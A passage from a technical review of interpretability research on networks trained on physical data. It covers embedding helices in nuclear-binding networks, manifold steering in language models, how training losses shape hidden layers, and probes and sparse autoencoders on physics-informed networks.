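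They also rearranged the activations of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. Its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, and every predicted class in the training set stayed the same, though the exact outputs did not. When they required identical outputs, they could still change which images had similar activations, using steps such as rescaling units or adding units with no outgoing weights.

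The training method can still have a consistent effect on geometry. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues compared three training methods that use labels with seven that don't, using the same architecture and image collection. In the later layers, networks trained with labels packed each category of object into a smaller region with fewer dimensions. In networks trained without labels, the regions were larger but more similarly oriented. This alignment was associated with lower error when a linear regression predicted how an object appeared in the image, which makes sense if a single regression has to work across several categories. The difference disappeared when Kuoch and colleagues sorted the images into random groups.

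### A network trained on atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used PCA to look for known physics in networks trained on nuclear data. A nucleus has Z protons and N neutrons, A = Z + N particles in all, and its binding energy is the energy needed to break it apart. A classic formula treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

E_B = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

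The volume term grows with the number of particles. The surface term corrects for particles at the edge, which have fewer neighbours, and the Coulomb term corrects for the electrical repulsion between protons. The asymmetry term lowers the binding energy when N and Z differ. The pairing term δ raises it when both are even and lowers it when both are odd. The formula leaves out shell structure, which makes nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 50 and 82, unusually stable.

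The network receives Z and N as symbols. Each number has its own list of learned values, called an embedding. These values start out random, so initially nothing marks 21 as the number after 20. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on up to ten quantities for 3,363 nuclei, including the binding energy, the charge radius and the separation energies, which are the energies needed to remove a single proton or neutron.

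After training, the first principal component of the embeddings put the numbers roughly in order, and the first three components formed a helix. Another prominent pattern separated even numbers from odd ones. Random embeddings have no such order, so training must have produced it, unlike the rings in the oscillator example. PCA is also more informative here than a simple probe, because with fewer than 200 neutron numbers in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, a linear readout can fit any labels. A probe's fit would be evidence of structure in the embeddings only if it held on numbers left out of the fitting.

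#### Matching components to physical terms

Kitouni and colleagues then turned to the last hidden layer, whose weighted sum is the output. They treated each principal component as a function of Z and N and compared it with terms from nuclear theory using cosine similarity:

sim(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x lists the component's values for all the nuclei, and y lists the term's values. Component 0 resembled the volume term, component 6 the pairing term, and component 4 a shell correction with steps at the magic numbers.

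They call this procedure a "simple matching heuristic" and show a few of the matches that looked compelling. They don't report how similar the best match among many components and candidate terms would be by chance. The test is weak for component 0 because the volume and surface terms have a correlation of 0.99 if A is spread evenly from zero to its maximum, so anything that rises steadily with A will match both. The other two matches are more persuasive because few terms alternate between even and odd numbers or change at the magic numbers.

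PCA can also create wave patterns that aren't in the data. Principal components are often wave-shaped when the data merely vary smoothly along a continuum. Kitouni and colleagues reply that such artefacts typically have a separate frequency for each component, and that their own components don't. This is a better defence of the even–odd split than of the helix, because smoothness can't explain the split.

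Interventions give stronger evidence. Kitouni and colleagues kept only a layer's leading components, set the rest to zero, and found that relatively few recovered most of the accuracy. They also fitted a helix to the embeddings, changed its shape and ran the network on the result. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted binding energies much as a larger volume term would. Widening it sharpened a curve in the predictions that they link to the asymmetry term. The network therefore uses these directions, although Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand how.

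#### Training on one quantity or many

Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on one quantity at a time and on all of them together, holding out half the data. Joint training lowered the test error for every quantity. But joint training also uses more measurements, so the lower error doesn't by itself show that the network learned better physics.

The helix appeared only when binding energy was among the training targets, and the even–odd split was clearest in networks trained on separation energies. A neutron's separation energy is the difference between two neighbouring binding energies, E_B(Z, N) − E_B(Z, N − 1). Subtraction turns the large volume term into a constant, so the even–odd pattern makes up much more of the remaining variation. As with q and E, switching targets changes the scale of each effect far more than the information content, since a complete table of separation energies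 contains almost the same information as a table of binding energies.

Weight decay mattered too. Without it, networks reached broadly similar test accuracy and still arranged the numbers continuously, but the helix was gone.

A researcher's choice of targets can affect how clearly the embeddings show physical structure. For an earlier version of the network, *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) added a target, the difference between the measured binding energy and the liquid-drop formula. This made the shell structure stand out early in training, but the final embeddings and predictions were similar without it.

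#### What later work adds

*The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025) explains the geometry of a simpler version trained on binding energies alone. The embeddings formed a double helix, with one strand for protons and one for neutrons. The volume term depends on Z + N, so position along the axis is proportional to Z on one strand and N on the other. The asymmetry term depends on (Z − N)², which stays the same when both numbers rise by the same amount, so the same arrangement can repeat along the axis. Weight decay pulls the embeddings inwards. When Richardson and colleagues rescaled the first component in a frozen network, the volume part of the prediction changed by the same factor, as expected from this explanation.

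The magic numbers didn't stand out in these embeddings. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separation energies in training. But the network fitted its training data to within 0.01 MeV, while the liquid-drop formula, which leaves out shell effects, has a typical error of about 3 MeV. The network must have stored the shell effects somewhere that the plot didn't show.

In the last hidden layer, most of the smaller components were approximately a function of Z plus a function of N. Physicists had noticed this pattern in 1969 and largely forgotten it. Richardson and colleagues used a local version of it, based on the measured energies of neighbouring nuclei, to correct the leading physics model, reducing its error from 0.28 MeV to below 0.12 MeV. This is better evidence than a visual match, because the pattern improved predictions outside the network where they found it.

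Joint training has continued to show an advantage. In *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI*, Giacalone, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2026) predicted each measured charge radius using networks that were not trained on it. Training on several quantities cut the error from 0.0760 to 0.0147 femtometres. But the predictions missed a well-known zigzag in the radii of mercury isotopes. Giacalone and colleagues also say they have not yet established how the relevant correlations arise inside the network.

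### Quantities that lie on a curve

A helix has no single direction that represents the number it encodes. For a simpler case, suppose the oscillator's energy is fixed and a layer stores its phase φ, the angle that measures how far it is through its cycle, as the point (cos φ, sin φ). If φ is uniformly distributed from −π to π, the best linear probe for φ has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, even though the layer determines φ exactly.

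*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) introduced linear field probing, which extends linear probes to such cases. An ordinary probe has one direction for the whole quantity, while a field probe has a direction Ψ(θ) for each possible value θ. The score for a value is the dot product Ψ(θ)·h, and the readout is the value with the highest score. For the circle, Ψ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ) gives a score of cos(φ − θ), which is highest at θ = φ, so the readout is exact. A family of probes is more flexible than a single probe, so comparisons with untrained networks matter at least as much as they do for ordinary probes.

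In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the language model Llama 3.2. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. Activations for different means lay along a curve. Probes for nine means between 300 and 700 identified the correct mean with 0.87 accuracy at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. The probes' directions changed smoothly from one mean to the next. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, so it described just one stretch of the curve.

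A linear probe can work even when activations lie on a curve. If a layer's two units hold q and q², the activations lie on a parabola, but a probe can read q perfectly from the first unit. Editing an activation along the probe's direction, however, changes q but not q², which moves the point off the parabola. Sarfati and colleagues saw a similar effect when they moved activations in a straight line from those representing a mean of 300 towards those representing 700. Halfway along, the model's predictions had about the right mean but far too wide a spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to its proper value.

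In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured how well such curves match a model's behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities and compared the distances between answers along the two curves. The table gives the correlation with distance along the output curve.

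| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved the activations along a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

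*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an article by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes an experiment with "mountain car", a physical system in which a car rolls in a valley between two hills. Researchers trained a network to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. The embeddings of images with the car in different positions formed a curve. Moving an activation along this curve moved the car smoothly over the hills in the predicted image, while moving it in a straight line produced garbled images or made the car jump to another place.

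The string alone is weak evidence that the network learned physics, because the images differ only in the car's position, and any continuous network, trained or not, maps such a series of images to a curve. The edits are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses the encoded position when it draws the next image. They also make failed interventions harder to interpret. If an edit along a probe's direction garbles the output or has no useful effect, the network may still use the quantity, and the edit may have failed because it moved the activations off the curve.

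## How a training loss can shape hidden layers

A loss is calculated from a network's outputs, and many different hidden-layer activations can produce the same outputs. Changing the loss can therefore change what a hidden layer encodes, but it doesn't have to. The size of the effect depends largely on how much spare capacity the layer has.

### How the error reaches a hidden layer

Let h be the activation of the last hidden layer and W the output weights, so that the prediction is Wh. If the loss is the squared error ½‖y − Wh‖², the change in h that lowers it fastest is

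−∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(y − Wh)

The term in brackets is the error in the output, and multiplying it by Wᵀ carries it back to the hidden layer. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) gives the matching equation for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The only difference is that a function called softmax first turns Wh into probabilities.

The oscillator network has 50 hidden units but only two outputs, so Wᵀ(y − Wh) is always a weighted sum of the two rows of W. At any moment, the loss pushes each activation only within the plane those rows span, not in the 48 directions perpendicular to it. The error reaches earlier layers in the same way, through all the weights after them.

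The initial weights mostly determine what the other directions contain, because they mix a little of every input into them. This mixture can survive training without weight decay, but weight decay gradually shrinks it because the training error produces no gradient to counter the decay. A wider layer has more of these directions, so it can hold more information that the output doesn't need.

### One hidden unit, two losses

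Suppose a network receives two independent inputs with mean zero. One is a physical parameter a with variance 1, and the other is a surface variation b, such as brightness, with variance 4. Its hidden layer is a single linear unit, h = w_a a + w_b b.

We first train the network to reconstruct both inputs from h. The inputs have a total variance of 5, of which the best readout explains

(w_a² · 1 + 4w_b² · 4) / (w_a² + 4w_b²)

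This is a weighted average of 1 and 4, so it is highest when w_a = 0. The trained unit contains only b, and a probe for a has an R² of 0.

Next, we train the same network to predict a target equal to a. The readout explains w_a² / (w_a² + 4w_b²) of the target's variance, which is highest when w_b = 0. The unit then contains only a, and the probe has an R² of 1. If the target were a + b/2 instead, the unit would contain that sum and the probe's R² would be 0.5.

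With two hidden units, the reconstruction error reaches zero only if the layer retains both inputs. The network trained to predict a must also retain a, since its output is a linear readout of the layer. A probe for a therefore scores 1 whichever loss is used. It would almost certainly score 1 before training too, because two random combinations of a and b are enough to recover both.

| Hidden units | Training loss | R² for a | R² for b |
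|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconstruct a and b | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Predict a | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Reconstruct a and b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Predict a | 1 | Usually 1 without weight decay, falling towards 0 with it |

Reconstruction dropped a only because a varied less than b. If a were a length, recording it in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its variance by 10,000, and the reconstruction loss would then keep a and drop b. The one-unit results alone therefore don't show that prediction leads to physical structure and reconstruction to surface patterns.

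Balestriero and LeCun (2024) solved the general linear case in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, minimising the error on a target plus λ times the reconstruction error. The solution becomes ordinary least squares as λ approaches zero and PCA as λ grows. In the one-unit example with target a, the unit holds a when λ is below 1/3 and b when λ is above 1/3.

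They also measured how wide a layer has to be before the best features for reconstructing images are good enough for classifying them. For images without backgrounds, a layer about 20% as wide as the input was enough. For TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the features became more suitable for classification only in proportion to the layer's width, and were fully suitable only when the layer was as wide as the input. The components that matter for classification are often those with little variance. A classifier reached 45% accuracy when trained on the TinyImageNet components that explain 90% of pixel variance, and 55% when trained on low-variance components that explain only 20%.

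Short training can have a similar effect to a narrow layer. Balestriero and LeCun's autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, learned the high-variance components first. Even among networks with the same final reconstruction error, accuracy at classifying ten kinds of image ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

Training on labels can remove surface variation more reliably than training on reconstruction. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* that a linear model trained on labels learns to ignore irrelevant noise if it has enough data. A linear model trained on reconstruction does so only if the random distortions applied to its training inputs resemble the noise closely enough. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) found in *Predictive Closure* that with latent prediction, where a network predicts its own learned summary of the data, which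 features the network keeps also depends on which ones help predict one another.

### Why predicting the next state does not require the energy

The oscillator's next state is a function of its current state, s′ = F(s). Suppose a network also computed the energy E and predicted s′ with some function g(s, E(s)). Because E is calculated from s, this is still a function of s alone. A predictor that doesn't use the energy can therefore reach the same accuracy, so the loss does not favour a network that represents E separately.

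Liao and Cao describe next-state prediction from the full state as the worst case for finding a network that depends on a conserved quantity. Their argument explains why their two-unit pendulum layer had no unit left for the energy, since it needed both for the angle and the angular velocity. It also fits their wave network's low score for energy after next-state training.

The energy may still be readable under this argument, because a few nonlinear units can make it readable by accident, as in the untrained ReLU layer. The argument also concerns information, not computation, so a network might still compute the energy as a convenient intermediate step. A pendulum takes longer to complete a large swing than a small one, so how far it moves through its cycle in a given time depends on its energy. For a long time step, a network could calculate the energy, use it to find the frequency and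 then advance the phase. With few units, that might be easier than other methods. It would have no such advantage for the mass on a spring, whose frequency is the same at every amplitude.

Energy becomes useful when the input is incomplete. If the oscillator network received the position and direction of motion but not the speed, it could calculate the speed from an energy value stored earlier, since |v| = √(2E − x²). Energy is also useful when the target depends on it, as when a network must predict the furthest point a pendulum will reach.

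#### Features that help only with other predictions

A transformer makes a prediction at every position in a sequence, so the loss can shape an activation in several ways. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) distinguishes three. In the direct route, the loss on the prediction at the same position shapes the activation. In "pre-caching", the loss on later predictions shapes it, because those predictions use the activation through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. In "circuit sharing", the network learns a feature at positions where it is useful, and the feature also appears elsewhere because every position uses the same weights.

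Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The probes were less accurate on these squares than on the others, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

Rofin and colleagues repeated the training run to find out why the network encoded squares that were irrelevant to the next move. They estimated how far the direct route, pre-caching and circuit sharing each moved the activations towards their final encoding. For these squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The intervals were positive for pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9).

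The training loss can make a network encode a quantity that is irrelevant to the next output if later predictions need it. This wouldn't apply to the oscillator's energy if every position in the sequence contained the full state, because later predictions wouldn't need the energy.

Not every feature depends on these indirect routes. Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on children's stories and blocked the pre-caching route in some of them. Blocking it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features did about as well as in the unblocked models.

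### Which features become linearly readable

For a linear probe to work, a layer must keep a quantity and also represent it along a consistent direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of language to argue that training favours such directions through the combination of cross-entropy on the next token (a word or piece of a word) and gradient descent's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

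*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) predicts which directions a hidden layer will preserve. The theory assumes a fixed list of combinations of input features, called interactions, and a hidden layer too narrow to hold them all. Training with next-token cross-entropy then preserves the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. If the interactions are orthogonal, the priority of each is the product of how common and how useful it is.

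The one-unit example follows a similar rule, although its loss is squared error. If the network has to output c_a a and c_b b, the unit keeps whichever input has the larger variance multiplied by its squared coefficient. For reconstruction, both coefficients are 1, so the product for b is four times the product for a, and the unit keeps b. If the outputs were 3a and b, the products for a and b would be in the ratio 9 to 4, and the unit would keep a. By the same reasoning, a narrow layer in the spring network should drop x² + v², which varies a lot but adds nothing to the prediction of the next state.

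When interactions overlap, the theory predicts only which subspace survives, after a rescaling that removes the correlations between interactions, and no longer ranks them individually. Named physical variables then have no special status, and a layer may preserve a mixture of several. The predicted directions were the most linearly readable in synthetic tests, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective directions for steering the network's behaviour.

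#### How directions line up during training

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies whether a concept has the same direction in different contexts. Each object in the data has two binary properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives one shape direction, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. If the two directions are the same, their cosine similarity is 1, and a shape probe fitted on red objects is more likely to work on blue ones.

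The similarity falls if the layer also encodes an interaction, a component that is positive for red squares and blue circles and negative for the other two classes. Let ν be the strength of this component relative to that of shape. The similarity is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends with

ν_hidden = √(ν_input · ν_target)

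If the target contains no interaction, the directions end up parallel whatever the inputs look like. If ν is 1 for the inputs and 0.25 for the target, the hidden layer ends up with a ν of 0.5, which gives a similarity of 0.33. The target has more influence in deeper networks. With six hidden layers, the similarity in the last one would be 0.53.

These solutions require strong assumptions. The loss must be squared error, and the output weights must always be optimal for the current hidden layer. The effects of shape, colour and their interaction must also be orthogonal in the inputs, the targets and the initial hidden layer.

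The similarity also depends on the initial weights. When they are very small, it can climb close to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value. Two networks trained with the same loss could therefore give different probe results because one started with larger weights or trained for longer.

Yang and colleagues analysed nonlinear networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. With a smooth S-shaped activation function, the layer behaved much like the linear network. With ReLU units, the geometry depended less on the targets and more on the inputs. Even targets with no interaction produced parallel directions only if the interaction in the inputs was no stronger than shape. Since a loss acts through its targets, changing the loss may affect the geometry of a ReLU network less than the linear formula suggests.

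Yang and colleagues checked several predictions in less idealised networks. In small image networks trained on coloured shapes, the final similarity rose with depth, and its peak fell as the initial weights grew. They also proved that ReLU and the S-shaped function never make the directions more parallel, and tested this in DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4 by removing the nonlinearity just before the layer they measured. In Gemma 4, removing it made the directions more parallel for all 18 language pairs tested, such as English and Spanish, and raised probe accuracy in new contexts by about one percentage point on average. These experiments support the predictions about depth, initial weights and nonlinearity, but didn't compare different losses.

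### Squared error and cross-entropy

Under both squared error and cross-entropy, the error passes back through the same weights, but the two losses can lead to different training paths. With squared error and suitable initial weights, a linear network learns each pattern in the data independently. The learned strength of each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve until it matches the target, and the strongest patterns are learned first.

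Cross-entropy links the patterns, because softmax makes each probability depend on all the outputs. The outputs never settle, since a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite output. Garrod and colleagues show that learning slows exponentially as the outputs grow and can stall for a long time near a poor arrangement. The two losses give the same dynamics only while the outputs are small, or if training adjusts the outputs directly with no hidden layer. *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* (2026) extends the analysis to classes of unequal size. With such classes, a network trained on cross-entropy also learns patterns one after another, but their relative strengths can overshoot their final values.

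Garrod and colleagues also proved that cross-entropy training ends in "neural collapse", where all examples of a class have the same activation and the class averages are equally far apart. Their proof treats the hidden activations as freely adjustable and requires classes of equal size and special initial weights. Researchers often see the same pattern in large image classifiers, though. If a network trained to sort oscillators into energy bands collapsed completely, a probe on its last hidden layer could identify the band but not differences in energy within it. A network trained with squared error to output the energy would have to keep those differences.

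### Following the loss in language models

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested whether the loss acts on the directions that probes find. They used 19 training checkpoints from two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they fitted linear probes for 12 properties of words, such as part of speech and frequency, and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.

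They then measured the share of the squared gradient that lay in each probe's directions. Ten random directions in a 1,000-dimensional layer would capture 1% on average, so a probe with ten directions that captured 4%, four times as much, would score log₂ 4 = 2. From this score they subtracted the score of a probe trained on random word labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. They called the result Concept Energy, which is unrelated to physical energy.

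In the larger model, 59% of the measurements were above zero during the first 32 training steps, compared with 90% from step 64 onwards. Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For several properties, Concept Energy then fell while the probe's score stayed high, so a probe can still read a property after the loss has become less sensitive to it.

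One would expect this order if the loss helped create the readable directions. However, this is evidence only about timing, and Wang and colleagues did not train comparison models with a different loss.

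## Networks trained on a physical equation

The oscillator network's loss measures only errors in the predicted state. The loss of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) includes a known physical equation, so PINNs are a good test of whether a loss can make hidden layers encode physical structure. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) introduced these networks to solve known equations and to infer unknown ones from data.

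### What the loss requires

The Burgers equation describes the velocity u of a simplified fluid at position x and time t:

u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx

The subscripts stand for derivatives, so u_t is the rate of change of u over time and u_xx is the curvature of the velocity profile. The advection term u u_x lets fast fluid catch up with slower fluid ahead of it. The diffusion term ν u_xx, where ν is the viscosity, smooths differences in velocity. At low viscosity, the fluid can form a shock, a narrow region where the velocity changes abruptly.

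A PINN for this equation takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û of the velocity there. It learns a single solution over a stretch of space and time, whereas the oscillator network learns a rule that leads from any state to the next. The residual measures how far the estimate violates the equation:

r = û_t + û û_x − ν û_xx

If x runs from −1 to 1 and the velocity is zero at both ends, the loss is

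L = w_F⟨r²⟩ + w_I⟨(û(x, 0) − u₀(x))²⟩ + w_B⟨û(±1, t)²⟩

where the averages ⟨ ⟩ are over random points, u₀ is the starting velocity and the w's are weights. The three terms penalise violations of the equation, a wrong starting profile and a wrong velocity at the ends. Nobody has to supply the solution, because the equation, the start and the boundaries determine it.

Patil and colleagues, whose *PhysSAE* is the most detailed study of what these networks encode, describe the advection and diffusion terms as quantities that a PINN has to compute and balance. But the network itself computes only û. Separate software finds the derivatives by applying the chain rule through all the layers. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so û_xx is the same weighted sum of their second derivatives. For a unit h = tanh(a), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, the second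 derivative is

h_xx = (1 − h²)(a_xx − 2h a_x²)

which is not a linear function of the activations. A network could therefore reach zero loss without a linear probe being able to read u_xx from its last layer.

The exact solution would also give zero loss if the network were trained directly on the solution's values, so the two losses differ only when the network is imperfect. An error of 0.001 sin(100x) in û adds at most a millionth to the squared error in the values, but it changes û_xx by up to 10. The residual loss therefore penalizes errors in derivatives much more heavily. This might make derivatives easier to read from the hidden layers, but experiments would have to test that.

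### Probing networks for twelve equations

Patil and colleagues trained 36 networks, three on each of 12 problems. Each network had five hidden layers of 128 tanh units. The problems included the heat equation, the Schrödinger equation for a quantum wave and several versions of the Burgers equation. As targets for the probes, they used fields from exact formulas or separate numerical solutions. Fields calculated from a network's own output would have been a poor test, because a probe can always recover that output from the last layer, whether or not it is correct.

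The paper compares each score with those of 20 to 23 null networks, five of them untrained and the rest trained on other problems. The table gives R² for probes on the last hidden layer. Its final column gives the R² of a cubic polynomial in x, t and the network's output û, which shows how much of each term one could work out from the output alone.

| Problem | Term | Trained networks | 95th percentile of null networks | Polynomial in x, t and û |
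|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, sine-wave start | Advection | 0.450 | 0.074 | – |
| | Diffusion | 0.657 | 0.072 | – |
| Burgers, bell-shaped start | Advection | 0.993 | 0.558 | 0.84 |
| | Diffusion | 0.991 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | Advection | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.81 |
| | Diffusion | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | Advection | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.96 |
| | Diffusion | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.70 |

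The last three problems were a confirmation test. Before training any network on them, Patil and colleagues recorded five predictions. One was that probes for every term would beat the null networks by at least 0.05. Another, a negative control, was that probes for the absolute velocity, which almost any network represents, would not beat them by that margin. All five predictions held, as did 23 of the 24 individual checks.

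The equation's terms became readable late in the network. For Burgers' equation with a sine-wave initial condition, R² at the third layer was only 0.057 for advection and 0.027 for diffusion.

The polynomial explains most of the advection terms, so a probe that recovers them may detect little beyond the output. It explains much less of the diffusion terms, so recovering those is stronger evidence that the network encodes more than its output. The comparison is rough because the polynomial has 20 adjustable weights and the probe has 128.

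On the heat equation, the null networks tied with the trained ones, even though the trained networks had solved the equation to within 0.1%. A tie therefore doesn't mean that training failed.

### The equation or the shape of its solution

The null networks show that training on the right problem mattered. But a problem consists of both an equation and a starting profile, and the results suggest that the probes respond mainly to the shape of the particular solution.

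For the bell-shaped start, the 23 null networks included three trained on the same Burgers equation with the same viscosity but a sine-wave start. The 95th percentile of the null networks' R² for the diffusion term was 0.149. At most two of the 23 can score above it, so at least one of these three scored 0.149 or less. Training on the equation was not enough to make that network's activations encode the diffusion term of a different solution. This makes sense because a PINN's activations are fixed functions of x and t. The probe tests whether a weighted sum of those functions can reproduce a given field, and functions suited to one solution may not suit another.

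A version of the problem with lower viscosity, and therefore a sharper shock, gave the opposite result. For the steepness |u_x|, the trained networks scored 0.537, below the null networks' 95th percentile of 0.815. The high null scores probably came from the three ordinary Burgers networks, which were again in the null set. Those networks were trained on a similar solution, because both problems start from a sine wave and the shock forms in the same place. Three high scores are enough to set the 95th percentile of 23 networks.

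A researcher could separate the effect of the residual loss from that of the solution by training the same network directly on the solution's values until it is equally accurate, then fitting the same probes. None of the 36 networks was trained this way.

A network trained on values could plausibly score well too. Near a shock, the velocity profile resembles −tanh(kx) with a large k. If a layer contains the units tanh(kx − 0.5), tanh(kx) and tanh(kx + 0.5), adding the outer two and subtracting twice the middle one approximates the second derivative of tanh(kx), up to a constant factor, with an R² above 0.99. A network needs steep units to fit the shock, whichever loss it is trained with, and a probe can read the diffusion term from several such units at slightly different positions. But small ripples in the output of a network trained on values could make its derivatives inaccurate, so the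 experiment is needed to settle the question.

The closest comparison is by Basir and Senocak (2022), in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks*. They trained the same architecture to represent u = sin(ωπx), either on values of u or, as a physics-informed neural network (PINN), on a simple equation that specifies u_xx. At ω = 15, the network trained on values had a relative error of about 0.03, while the PINN's was 16.5. The weight distributions of the networks trained on values were similar for every ω, but those of the PINNs changed as ω grew.

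Basir and Senocak attribute the PINN's failure to the mismatch in scale between the terms of its loss. At ω = 15, u_xx is about 2,200 times as large as u, so the squared residual can far exceed the boundary error. But only the boundary term can rule out an added straight line, because a line's second derivative is zero. The comparison shows that the choice of loss can determine whether a network finds the solution. Basir and Senocak did not examine activations, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether two networks that both find the solution encode it differently.

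### Sparse autoencoders and edits

Besides probes, Patil and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions, or latents, without any physical labels. After standardising an activation h, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, Ah + b)

and rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

where each dₖ is a direction of length 1 and zₖ is the strength of that latent. Training adjusts A, b, c and the directions to minimise

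‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The penalty on the strengths pushes most of them to zero, so each latent is active only for some inputs. Patil and colleagues used 512 latents for the 128 units in a layer. About 170 were active at a typical point in space and time, so the codes were only moderately sparse.

They then correlated each latent's strength with the physical fields. Some latents followed recognisable features, such as the moving pulse in the Schrödinger problem. Across the six problems used to develop the method, the best latent beat the null networks for 13 of 25 quantities, compared with 16 for linear probes. A single latent usually captured only part of what a probe could recover. For the Burgers equation with a bell-shaped initial condition, the best latent had a correlation of 0.68 with the size of the diffusion term, so it explained less than half of that term's variance.

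The directions depended on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Patil and colleagues paired up the directions from two training runs and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.27, barely above the 0.255 for random dictionaries. The latents' activity patterns were much more stable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between the best matches. Interpreting where a latent is active is therefore safer than interpreting its direction.

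#### What happens when a latent is removed

Patil and colleagues tested whether the latents matter by subtracting one latent's contribution from the activations of a frozen network and recomputing the solution. They measured how much of the change in the solution fell in the 20% of the domain where the matching physical quantity was largest. If the change were spread evenly, 20% of it would fall there.

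| Component removed | Share of the change in that region |
|---|---|
| Latent that best matches the quantity | 48–49% |
| Unrelated latent with a similar overall effect on the output | 21–26% |
| Principal component that best matches the quantity | 27–32% |

The ranges cover edits at the last three hidden layers. At the last layer, the test adds no information beyond the correlation, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Removing a latent there changes the solution exactly in proportion to the latent's strength, so the map of the change is the latent's activity map. At the two earlier layers, the maps still had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.91. The unrelated latents were chosen for having a correlation below 0.3 with the quantity, so most of them were bound to affect the solution elsewhere.

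The comparison with PCA has a similar limitation. When Patil and colleagues edited the fourth layer, 80% of a latent's effect fell within 15% of the domain, compared with 39% of the domain for a principal component. But unrelated latents were just as concentrated, at 14%. The narrow effects come from the sparsity of the codes and would appear even if the latents had no physical meaning.

A more relevant test is whether removing a latent makes the network violate its equation. At the fourth layer, removing a matching latent increased the squared residual 2.2 times as much as removing an unrelated one for the heat equation, and 3.4 times as much for the Schrödinger equation. For the Fisher–KPP equation, which models a spreading population, the ratio was only about 0.1. When Patil and colleagues removed a latent associated with one term of the equation, that term changed the most in about half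 of the cases, no more often than when they removed an unrelated latent. The diffusion term is decodable, but these results don't show that the networks use it as a separate quantity.

### What failed networks encode

The networks failed on two equations. Their relative error was 0.93 on Allen–Cahn, which models a material separating into two phases, and 0.98 on fast convection, u_t + 30u_x = 0, whose solution is a wave moving at speed 30. A network that always output zero would have an error of 1.

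The fast-convection networks still beat the null networks on three of four quantities with probes and on all four with latents. For the velocity, its absolute value and its steepness, R² was only 0.16 to 0.20, but the 95th percentile of the null networks was at most 0.042. The wave oscillates 15 times during the simulation. Networks not trained to represent such rapid oscillations can hardly reproduce them, so even a weak encoding of the solution was enough to beat the null networks.

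The network's output explained about 3% of the variance in the true solution, while the probe explained 20% from the same layer. Both are weighted sums of the same activations, so much better output weights existed than the ones training found. The gap was wider in the Allen–Cahn networks, where the output was almost useless but a probe recovered the true solution with an R² of 0.947, though probes of null networks scored slightly higher.

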